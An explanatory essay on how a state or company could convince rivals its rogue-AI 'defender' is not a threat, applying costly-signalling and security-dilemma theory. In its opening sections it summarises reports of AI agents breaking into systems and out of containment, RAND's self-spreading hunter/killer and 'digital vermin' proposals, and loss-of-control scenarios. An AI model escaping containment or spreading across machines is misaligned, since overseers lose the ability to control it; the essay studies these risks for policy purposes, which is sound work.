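# How a State or Company Could Show Rivals That Its Defender AI Is Not a Threat

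## Why would a rival fear an AI built to stop rogue AI?

A defender AI is an AI system that a state or company has given the reach and authority to detect, contain or disable rogue AI, meaning AI that acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. The case for building defenders is that a rogue system copying itself across many machines might move too fast for human security teams, while another AI might keep up. But a program that can enter a foreign computer and shut down a rogue AI can also shut down other things there, and a rival government can't easily tell whether it will. Whoever deploys a defender therefore also has to persuade rivals that it isn't a threat. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly for navies and missiles. Very few have written about defender AI, so much of the argument has to draw on research about those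 older weapons.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. The definition above does not depend on the AI's motives, and neither do the ones researchers use. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, defines a rogue AI as a system that operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Both definitions cover an agent that escapes its restrictions while doing a routine assigned task.

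Limited cases of rogue AI activity have already happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. By October 2026, AI agents had done the first two, and Sourbut's main example is that year's swarm attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical. A defender that hunts rogue AI across the world mostly addresses full escape, and only some versions of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing in resilience now, since a defender could not regain control afterwards.

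### What a defender AI would do

A defender's least alarming work would be on its owner's own networks, where it would monitor for strange behaviour and find and patch software flaws. Much of this already exists. *From vulnpocalypse to patchmageddon*, a blog post from Axonius, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, describes frontier models finding so many vulnerabilities that no team can triage the patches in a single cycle. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from rogue-agent incidents.

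Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, has a broader idea called defensive deployment. Cautious developers deploy safe AI systems as soon as they can trust them, to reduce the damage done by less cautious developers' systems. *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) illustrates this with a fictional company, Magma, and a fictional international agency. Once Magma has systems that are both very powerful and reliably aligned (they behave as their developers intend), it deploys them around the world for "defense/deterrence/hardening" and helps the agency track and counter dangerous AI projects.

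Some defensive work, such as hardening a hospital's computers, threatens nobody, but the plan's most extreme measures could threaten a rival. If milder steps fail, the agency in Karnofsky's plan would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattack and a credible threat of military intervention, perhaps with advanced AI supplying the surveillance and the weapons. In a footnote, Karnofsky speculates that computing power could be cut off more gently with chips that other parties could, by prior agreement, monitor or in some circumstances shut down.

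Vermeer goes further into the hunting itself. The paper considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space and let the electromagnetic pulse damage electronics below. By Vermeer's rough estimate, covering a tenth of the Earth's land strongly enough would take about 150 detonations. Another is to shut down the internet, which has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, active or planned, and would be very hard to switch off. Next to these, the AI tools look almost modest. Vermeer describes two:

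- "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines wherever the rogue AI had spread and use up the computing power it needs. They would have to break into new systems and modify themselves to survive there. An off switch would be desirable, but Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it.
- "Hunter/killer AI" would spread in the same way, find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need advanced offensive cyber skills and enough ability to beat an adaptable opponent, and it would have to stay under human control or be aligned with humans.

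Vermeer suspects that the hunter/killer's last two requirements may be incompatible, because a tightly controlled AI could lose to an uncontrolled one. But the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines to steal. Vermeer thinks the two AI tools, both still proposals, are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but still calls them highly speculative. So in 2026 a defender's ability to guard its owner's networks largely exists already, but the abilities that would frighten a foreign government mostly haven't been built.

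### The security dilemma

A rival can fear a defender even when nobody has bad intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to.

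Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, to show why talking may not be enough to get states to cooperate. Several hunters can eat well if all of them stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may leave because he fears that another will leave first, and voicing that fear makes the others more nervous. States have the further problem that their leaders cannot bind their successors.

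How bad the dilemma gets depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis breaks this down into whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of attack, which drives arms races, and whether striking first brings an advantage, which drives crises. Leaders' beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 Europe's leaders hurried to mobilise because they thought attack had the advantage, when in fact trenches and machine guns strongly favoured defence.

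The other variable, differentiation, is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, Jervis thinks the dilemma nearly disappears. Peaceful states can recognise each other by buying visibly defensive equipment, and an aggressor gives warning by buying offensive weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought weapons could not be sorted this way, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes this for many weapons, but not all. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, keeps the enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost never purely defensive.

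Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists, but states can often live with it. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

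It is hard to say whether defender AI favors attack or defense. If models find flaws faster than people can patch them, as Axonius suggests, attack has the edge for now. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI is handicapped by having to work within the law. Better automatic patching could shift the balance toward defense, but nobody has settled how far. A government deciding whether to worry will go by what it believes the balance to be, much as governments did in 1914.

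A defender AI is hard to differentiate from an offensive weapon. The first item on Vermeer's list for a hunter/killer AI is the ability to break into new systems, stay there and run its own processes, but Jervis's definition of defence rules out entering foreign territory. The AI would also rely on surprise, because a rogue AI that knew the way in could block it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a class of weapon as fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations, and a hunter/killer AI with much independence would fit that description. The two differ in their choice of target, which an outsider can't see and the owner could change overnight. Even patching can create a threat, because rival states run a lot of the same commercial software. Until everyone has patched, the flaws a defender finds at home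 could also be used to break into rivals' machines.

Vermeer warns of this danger with the nuclear option. Without communication between governments and "credible signaling of intent", the detonations would look exactly like a first strike, and other nuclear powers might retaliate with nuclear weapons. For the AI tools, Vermeer lists the risks of unintended consequences, loss of control and weaknesses that the rogue AI might exploit, but not a rival's reaction, which probably belongs on the list. Officials who found an unknown self-spreading program in their power grid would have to work out whether it was the rogue AI, somebody's hunter or an ordinary attack, and they might have very little time. In an exercise described in RAND's 2025 report *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The report identified attribution as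 a key need, even though the exercise included no hunter.

### State A, State B and the language of signalling

Suppose State A deploys a defender AI. It patches and monitors A's own networks, and it can also follow a rogue AI onto machines abroad, including those in a rival, State B. B can observe some of A's actions but not its intentions. B must either tolerate the defender or sabotage it early, for example by attacking the data centres that run it while that still has a good chance of working.

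If A wants only protection, both states are better off if B tolerates the defender. A rogue AI on B's machines would harm B too, and sabotaging the defender would give up some of the protection against it and might start a war. But if A intends to use the defender against B, waiting could be disastrous for B. In a Stag Hunt, both players prefer to cooperate, but here B isn't sure that A does. How long B can safely wait depends on how well it would survive misjudging A. Jervis gives the example of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain, protected by the sea, could watch trouble on the Continent calmly, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to step in early. If State B can run its power stations by hand, it is in something like Britain's position.

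In signalling theory, the *sender* is the actor trying to reassure, here State A explaining its defender. The *receiver* is the rival that must decide what to believe, here B's government deciding whether to order sabotage or call it off. The sender's *type* is its hidden preference, benign or aggressive. A is benign if it would leave B's networks alone even if it could wreck them unnoticed. *Trust* is the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being benign, so B's trust rises if its spies find that A's planners never discuss B's power grid.

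*Cheap talk* is a statement that a benign and an aggressive sender can make equally easily. When A's foreign minister announces that the defender is purely defensive, B learns almost nothing, because an aggressive A would say the same thing. The goal in Karnofsky's scenario is to leave the same governments in charge of the same populations. A real company like Magma could promise that sincerely, but to B the promise would still be cheap talk.

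A *costly signal* is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, whether immediately, over time or only if it breaks its word. It reveals intent only if an aggressive sender would be less willing than a peaceful one to accept that loss. For example, if A removes the tools its defender would need to enter B's military networks, it gives up something an aggressive A would badly want to keep. Spending heavily on the defender doesn't show that A is peaceful, since a peaceful A and an aggressive A might both be willing to spend the money.

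Jervis describes a similar case from the Cold War. American anti-submarine forces existed partly to protect shipping from Soviet attack submarines, but they could also threaten the missile submarines that the Soviet Union relied on for retaliation. The owner of a defender AI could likewise direct it at a different target. Jervis suggested that it might be worth giving up some ability to protect shipping, against a threat unlikely to materialise, to reassure the Soviets about their missiles.

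*Reassurance* is convincing a rival that one will not attack or exploit it, as when B cancels its sabotage plan because it now believes A is benign. *Deterrence* is convincing a rival that attacking would do it more harm than good, and a deterred B might cancel the same plan for fear of retaliation. The two can look identical from outside, but a deterred B still thinks A is a threat and will act if it finds a safe way to do so. The two can also conflict. A public demonstration of how fast the defender gets into hostile systems might scare off saboteurs but also confirm B's fears. Missile defence has long posed a similar problem, since a state that can shield its own cities has less to fear from striking first.

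Karnofsky's scenario avoids most of this by assuming that Magma and the agency are both good actors and see each other that way. Karnofsky acknowledges that real relations could be less trusting, and warns that a government approached clumsily might decide "We'd better deploy the most advanced AI systems possible before our rivals do". State B doesn't start with that assumption of trust, so it has to judge State A by its actions and allow for the chance that A's next government will have different aims.

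## What separates a credible signal from cheap talk?

The standard answer comes from the economics of hiring. An employer who can't see how productive an applicant will be can look at their diploma instead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how the diploma could be informative even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it. Able people need less effort and money to get an education, so they are more willing to get a lot of it.

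*Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a simple example. One kind of worker produces 1 and the other produces 2. A year of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so either worker gains 1 by qualifying. If the employer requires a year and a half, the less productive worker doesn't get the education because it would cost 1.5, while the more productive worker gets it because it costs only 0.75. Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because the employer can tell the workers apart by their choices. If the employer requires only half a year, both workers get it and the employer can't tell them apart, which is called a *pooling* outcome. A signal is therefore informative only if it costs the wrong type more than they would gain from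 it and the right type less than they would gain.

State A's problem is harder than the workers' in one respect. Both workers gain equally from the employer's higher wage, but an aggressive A gains more from State B's tolerance than a benign A does, because it can later use the defender against B.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a working defender gives either type of A protection worth 10, and 2 of that comes from tools for chasing rogue AI into foreign networks. The same tools are worth another 10 to an aggressive A as weapons against B. If A sends no signal, B attempts sabotage, which has a 50% chance of destroying the defender. A can try to prevent this by burning money worth 3, or by removing the tools in a way B can check.

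| What happens | Value to a benign A | Value to an aggressive A |
|---|---|---|
| A sends no signal and B attempts sabotage | 5 | 10 |
| A burns 3 and B tolerates the defender | 7 | 17 |
| A removes the tools and B tolerates the defender | 8 | 8 |

Burning money leads to pooling, because both types of A gain by it and B can't tell them apart. Burning more would be worse, since a benign A would stop at 5 and an aggressive A would go on to 10. Removing the tools separates the types, because a benign A does better by removing them (8 against 5), while an aggressive A would rather keep them and risk sabotage (10 against 8).

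Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals if AI might give it overwhelming power. They too conclude that burning money is not a credible signal. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, so it will match whatever the restrained state is willing to pay up front.

Removing the tools doesn't always separate the types either. If sabotage worked four times in five, an aggressive A that kept its tools could expect only 4, so it would remove them too. B couldn't tell which type it faced, but it wouldn't need to know as long as the tools were really gone. Patell and Guest call a step that removes the feared option a *foreclosure guarantee*. Such a guarantee is difficult to provide with software, because A could keep a copy.

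### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides leaders' costly signals into two kinds. A leader who *sinks costs* spends something now that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. A leader who *ties hands* creates a penalty for not following through later, usually by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. That punishment is called an *audience cost*. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also makes war more likely.

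Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. The table lists them, with something the owner of a defender AI could do under each.

| | A pays whatever it does | What A pays depends on what it does |
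|---|---|---|
| **A pays now** | *Sunk cost:* A builds a centre for outside experts to test the defender. | *Reducible cost:* A deposits a large sum abroad and gets it back only if the defender stays out of B's networks for ten years. |
| **A pays later** | *Installment cost:* A commits to fund permanent monitoring of the defender's data centres. | *Tying hands:* A's president publicly promises that the defender will never enter B's networks without consent. |

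Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year. A receiver may discount such payments because they are in the future and the sender might stop making them. A's next government could cut the monitoring budget, so A might also have to tie its hands to make the installments believable.

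A threat gives the simplest example of a reducible cost. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but they will save lives if war comes. Because war would then do it less harm, its threat to fight is more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the sender recovers its money by *not* attacking. The deposit in the table is a version of their proposal to put assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until A has kept its promise. They count this among the more promising kinds of costly signal, but warn that it is unfamiliar and that even a very large deposit might be small compared with what an aggressive state could win.

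Most real acts mix several kinds of cost. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, the United States was spending money on ships, and Kennedy risked public humiliation if he backed down. By warning of "many months of sacrifice", he also committed the country to installment costs. In the same speech he said that the families of American personnel at Guantanamo had left the base that day. Their evacuation was a reducible cost, because it would make a war less painful. Quek notes that shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

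Pure sunk costs are hard to find. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear cases. States would rather spend the money on something useful, such as better odds in a war. The test centre in the table isn't a pure sunk cost either. A would have to staff it every year, would face embarrassment if it later locked the doors, and would probably end up with a better defender. For each of these effects, B would need to ask whether an aggressive A would mind it more than a peaceful A would.

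### Do people believe costlier signals?

In December 2017 Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults, one experiment for each kind of cost. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from some disputed territory. They also read that the cost attached to the threat was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

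| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Low-cost signals were no more credible than costless ones for sunk costs, tied hands and installments. Their average ratings were slightly lower, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. High costs raised credibility for sunk costs and tied hands. The evidence for installments is weaker, because the high-cost rating differed significantly from the low-cost one (p = 0.040) but not from the costless one (p = 0.147). Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, by 0.93 points at the low cost and 1.84 at the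 high cost.

The experiments show that adding a reducible cost makes a threat more believable, but not that it works better than a public commitment (tied hands) of the same size. A threat that costs nothing is the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have moved ratings by more than a point. Reducible costs started lowest, which complicates their apparent advantage. At a cost of 10 they finished level with tied hands (4.95 against 4.91), and at a cost of 2 they were slightly behind (4.04 against 4.18).

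People also may not act as they say they would in a survey. The earlier experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) had participants play signalling games against each other. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it. The cost was low, so the result is at least consistent with the later survey.

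### Threats and reassurances

Quek tested threats, but State A needs to reassure its rivals. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder, partly because of whom the signals hurt. A state that means to fight loses nothing by committing to a penalty for backing down, because it won't back down. It can therefore make the strongest commitment available, which a bluffer won't dare to match. Most of the reassuring signals that researchers have identified, such as cutting military forces, hurt even an honest sender by leaving it more exposed to other enemies. In A's case, one of those enemies is the rogue AI. If a benign A gives up the ability to follow a rogue system abroad, the system can hide there. To avoid this, A may settle for a weaker signal, which an aggressive state could copy.

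Reducible costs may transfer least well from threats of war to promises of peace, even though they had the largest effect in Quek's experiments. A state that threatens war recovers what it spent on weapons and shelters if it fights, because it would have needed them anyway. There is no such automatic refund for keeping a promise of peace, so somebody would have to design one, and both sides would have to trust whoever held the money.

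Tying hands has a different weakness. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not care about a broken promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it made their own country stronger. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or didn't appear at all, and notes that two studies with more encouraging results failed to replicate. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. The evidence is too mixed for B to rely on A's voters.

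A broken promise about defender AI is harder to detect than one in Quek's scenario, where everyone would know whether Country X had gone to war. If A's defender quietly enters B's networks, B might not notice for years, and neither A's voters nor the holder of a deposit can punish a breach they don't know about. Tied hands and reducible costs are therefore limited by B's ability to spot an intruder and prove where it came from. The promise also has to last much longer. X has to act on its threat as soon as Z refuses to leave, while B needs A to keep its word indefinitely, even if AI makes A much more powerful.

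Even if B discovered an intrusion, A's motive could still be unclear. Yoder notes that a state with hostile aims has good reason to attribute its unfriendly acts to a narrower concern. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources or national identity, which matter little to the United States, or about military power and shipping lanes, which matter a great deal. If B caught the defender inside its power grid, a hostile A could say it had been chasing a rogue AI, but a benign A would say the same and might be telling the truth. B would need a way to check, such as logs that A couldn't edit.

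### Evidence that is hard to fake

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) offers another way to sort evidence. It uses *signal* in a narrower sense, to mean a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An *index* is evidence that observers believe is inherently linked to what a state can do or intends to do, such as a private message they intercept. The foreign minister's assurance about A's defender is a signal, while any talk among A's planners that B's spies overhear is an index.

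By this reasoning, governments should discount signals heavily, and Jervis was puzzled that they send so many. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked for more military spending and planned fallout shelters. Jervis observed that these measures cost little and did little for America's military position. Quek's explanation is that some of them carried reducible costs. The shelters would have made a war less terrible for Americans, so they were some evidence that Kennedy was prepared to fight one.

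An index is hard to fake, but not impossible. If A suspects that B has bugged the room, A can stage a harmless planning meeting, and the more B relies on one kind of evidence, the more A gains by faking it. Physical facts are harder to fake than overheard talk. A would find it difficult to disguise how much electricity a large data centre uses, or to run a defender on chips it doesn't have. But these facts mostly show how powerful the defender is. B also wants to know what A will do with it, and the best evidence of that is in files that A can rewrite.

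### The four costs in AI policy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's scheme to AI in a 2023 report called *Decoding Intentions*. It covers military AI, AI and democratic values, and companies' releases of language models, but not defender AI. Its examples for the four kinds of cost are:

- **Tying hands:** national policy statements on AI, votes in international bodies, and public commitments to test models.
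- **Sunk costs:** licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on AI standards, and alternative design principles.

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a loss if it goes back on its word. This fits tying hands, but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. More importantly for State B, the definition leaves out whether the loss would be harder for an aggressive sender to bear. Two of the examples show how much this matters.

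B would learn very little from A building a testing facility, because an aggressive A would also want to know that its AI worked. It might want this more than a peaceful A would, since a cyberweapon that fails or spreads out of control could give the attack away. Both types would build the facility, an outcome called pooling. If A also let B's engineers in to test the defender that A actually uses, the building would cost the same, but an aggressive A would have something to hide and would find the visits much harder to accept than a peaceful A would. The access could reassure B even if the building were fairly cheap.

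Chip accounting is a more credible signal. The software and staff cost both types about the same, but an aggressive A that was secretly training an attack system would have to explain where the computing power went. This works only if B, or someone B trusts, can see the accounts, and if the accounts cover every large data centre. Patell and Guest warn that ruling out secret data centres might require intrusive tracking of computing power across the whole country. CSET notes a tension between transparency and security, which is acute here because even a benign A's honest inventory of its defender's data centres would give B's saboteurs a list of targets. The accounts would show B roughly how much computing power A was using, but not what A had told the defender to do with it.

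## Do signals still work if AI will soon shift the balance of power?

State A makes its promises while State B can still stop it, but A will keep or break them later, when AI may have made it far stronger. In the worst case for B, A gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest use a simple game-theory model to work out which of the four kinds of cost could still persuade B not to attack first. They wrote about the United States and powerful AI in general, so applying their results to a defender AI extends their argument.

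### The game

The game runs in three steps:

1. Chance decides whether A is benign or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. A then chooses how large a signal to send. The size of the signal is *m*, and it can be zero.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack A straight away. If it does, the game ends and each side loses *c*, the cost of the conflict.
3. If B waits, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs B an amount called *V_B*, which is larger than c. An aggressive A gains *V_D* by it, while a benign A gains nothing. If A holds back, B loses nothing.

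Suppose, using made-up numbers, that c is 10, V_B is 100 and V_D is 50. If A sends no signal, B must choose between a sure loss of 10 and a risk of losing 100. B will wait only if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is at most 10%, so its trust in A must be at least 90%.

How A's signal changes A's payoffs depends on the kind of cost. The table shows the payoffs for an aggressive A. A benign A has the same payoffs, except that it doesn't get the 50 for exploiting B.

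| Kind of cost | B attacks early | B waits and A exploits B | B waits and A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −10 − m | 50 − m | −m |
| Installment | −10 | 50 − m | −m |
| Tying hands | −10 | 50 − m | 0 |
| Reducible | −10 − m | 50 − m | 0 |

Sunk costs can't distinguish a benign A from an aggressive one, for the same reason that burning money couldn't in the earlier example. To prevent an attack, a benign A would accept a loss of up to 10, while an aggressive A would accept up to 60, because it would also get the chance to gain 50. Installment costs have the same limits. Patell and Guest prove that this holds for any numbers, as long as exploitation is worth something to an aggressive A.

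Tied hands work differently, because A pays only if it exploits B. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait for its advantage, break its word and come out 10 ahead. With a penalty of 50 it has nothing left to gain, and Patell and Guest assume that it then holds back. Both types are willing to accept a penalty of that size, because neither expects to pay it and both want to avoid the attack. B still can't tell which type it faces, but it can safely wait. (B does have to treat any A that refuses to commit as aggressive, or A would have no reason to commit.)

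Reducible costs restrain both types at the same point, so a deposit of 50 or more would be enough. But they are riskier for A, because if B attacks anyway, A loses the deposit as well as suffering the attack. A would therefore want to know that B accepted the arrangement before making the deposit.

Tied hands and reducible costs can also distinguish an aggressive A from a benign one, but only if an aggressive A would lose something by holding back. Suppose it expects B to build powerful AI later and erase its lead, a loss of 15, and the penalty for exploiting B is 65. If an aggressive A commits, it loses 15 whether it exploits B or holds back, so it would rather refuse to commit and fight now, which loses it only 10. A benign A commits and loses nothing. In general, the expected loss from holding back has to be at least c, the loss from fighting, and the penalty has to be at least V_D + c,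 which is 60 here.

This kind of separation does B little good, because B learns that A is aggressive, attacks and loses 10. When both types commit and hold back, B loses nothing, even though it learns nothing about A. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sees something similar in the outbreak of the Second World War in Europe. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years. Learning more about them made war more likely, because Britain became confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

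### Why a stronger A might break its word

Powell's main argument is that a rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. In his model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory, and either can fight for all of it at any time. The state that is weak today would like to avoid war by promising the other a generous share permanently. But both sides know that once it has grown strong, it will be able to demand more and will do so.

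Suppose A would have a 40% chance of winning a war today and will soon have an 80% chance, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever the two are dividing. If B fights now, it can expect 60% of what survives, or 48% of the original. If B waits, A will be able to demand 64%, since it could expect that much from fighting, and B will keep only 36%. As long as B cares enough about the long run, it does better by fighting now. If A's chance rose only to 60%, A could demand just 48%, and B would wait because it would keep 52%. With these numbers, B fights if A's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A slow rise is less likely to lead to war because it gives A more time to compensate B while B is still strong.

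This problem differs from the one in the hiring examples. Even if B were certain that A's leaders meant no harm, it might see that a much stronger A would have good reasons to renegotiate. A signal that only reveals A's intentions wouldn't solve this problem, but a penalty for exploiting B might, if it were large enough to deter a stronger A.

In Powell's example A's power rises on its own, but building a defender AI is a choice. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his research with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from a state's own military investment, as most large and rapid ones do. They find that these shifts lead to preventive war only when there is uncertainty about whether the state has invested. If B could see everything, A wouldn't start a threatening build-up, because it would know that B would attack. This gives A a reason to let B watch the defender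 being built. Watching helps less if B can't tell a threatening build-up from a harmless one, which is a large part of the problem with AI. A also has commercial reasons to keep building powerful AI, even if it never wanted a weapon.

Patell and Guest call the difficulty of signalling across such a change the *power-shift problem*. In their game, A must stand to lose 50 when it is tempted to break its promise, which may be years after making it. If AI made A ten times richer, losing a deposit of 50 might hurt it about as much as losing 5 would today. Foreign governments would have fewer ways to punish A, and A's past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do next, because it would never have had so much freedom before. Patell and Guest still think some penalty would remain, because A's leaders might prefer leading an admired, prosperous country to ruling as tyrants. They doubt this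 would be enough by itself, and propose ways to create larger penalties, such as keeping A's chips in another country.

A's temptation to exploit B might also be smaller than B fears. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state able to defeat a rival could still lose a lot by doing so. In Delaney's example, subduing China could distract the United States from its own rapid growth, deprive it of the gains from trade, and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk. If exploiting B were worth only 20 to A, a penalty of 20 would be enough. But B can't observe how much exploitation is worth to A, so a cautious B would want a penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive A it could plausibly be facing.

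### Why a benign A might not stay benign

A benign actor may not stay benign, because elections bring in new leaders and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the *type-shift problem*. Suppose B is certain that A is benign today but thinks there is a probability *p* that A will have turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. B loses an average of 100 × *p* by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it waits only if *p* is at most 10%. In general, the limit is c/V_B, here 10/100.

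That is a demanding standard for a system that might run for decades. If A had a 2% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass 10% in the sixth year. B might also expect the yearly chance to rise as A gets stronger. No official has ever held power like this, so B has no record of how officials tend to behave with it.

The 10% limit applies only if the penalty no longer restrains A after its leaders change. A penalty of 50 would still restrain the new leaders if it outweighed whatever they could gain. The type-shift problem is most serious when new leaders want to dominate B more than anyone had allowed for, or when they can cancel the penalty. A promise that A's president can withdraw is weak in both cases. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy would help a little by giving B fresh evidence about what A wants.

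They also note that A's restraint may not have to last forever. If B expects to catch up in ten years, it needs A to show restraint only until then. In Andrew Kydd's model, trust grows through a series of small risks. That takes time, and B might not have much of it if A's AI is improving quickly.

### What if B doubts that A will get that far?

In the game, A's decisive advantage is a given. A real government would be less sure, and might doubt that such an advantage is possible or that A is on course to get one. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier.

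One extra number, which isn't in their model, illustrates the effect. Let *q* be the probability that A gains a decisive advantage, and suppose for simplicity that A can't harm B without one. If B waits, it loses 100 only if A gains the advantage and also exploits it. With an attack still costing 10, the limits are:

| Chance that A gains a decisive advantage (q) | B waits if the chance that A would exploit it is at most |
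|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | 100% |

In the last row, B waits even if it is sure that A is aggressive. In the row above, a modest signal could change B's decision. Suppose B thinks that A has a 20% chance of gaining the advantage and would be 60% likely to exploit it. B's expected loss from waiting is then 12, so it attacks. If a signal lowered the 60% to 45%, the expected loss would fall to 9 and B would wait, although it would still think A quite likely to be aggressive.

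The illustration is too favorable to A in one respect, because a defender could do B serious harm, such as by breaking into its power grid, without giving A a decisive advantage. B's doubts could also disappear quickly if A's AI made a sudden leap, and reassurance that was enough a year earlier might then be far too little.

### Would a defender AI give A a decisive advantage?

A defender that only monitors and patches A's own networks comes nowhere near shifting the balance of power. One that hunts rogue AI on foreign machines comes closer, but B's nuclear weapons would probably still protect B. Delaney notes that states can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some warheads, perhaps dozens.

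Experts disagree about whether more powerful AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the debate. Some analysts worry that AI could find missile submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. James Fearon, who devised the distinction between sinking costs and tying hands, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

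A defender might still help A turn a small lead into a decisive one. It is designed to disable AI systems on other people's machines, so A could use it to hold back B's AI projects and keep B from ever catching up. A could excuse this by claiming that B's most advanced system had gone rogue. Delaney lists interference with rivals' AI development among the ways a country with a large enough lead could make its position decisive.

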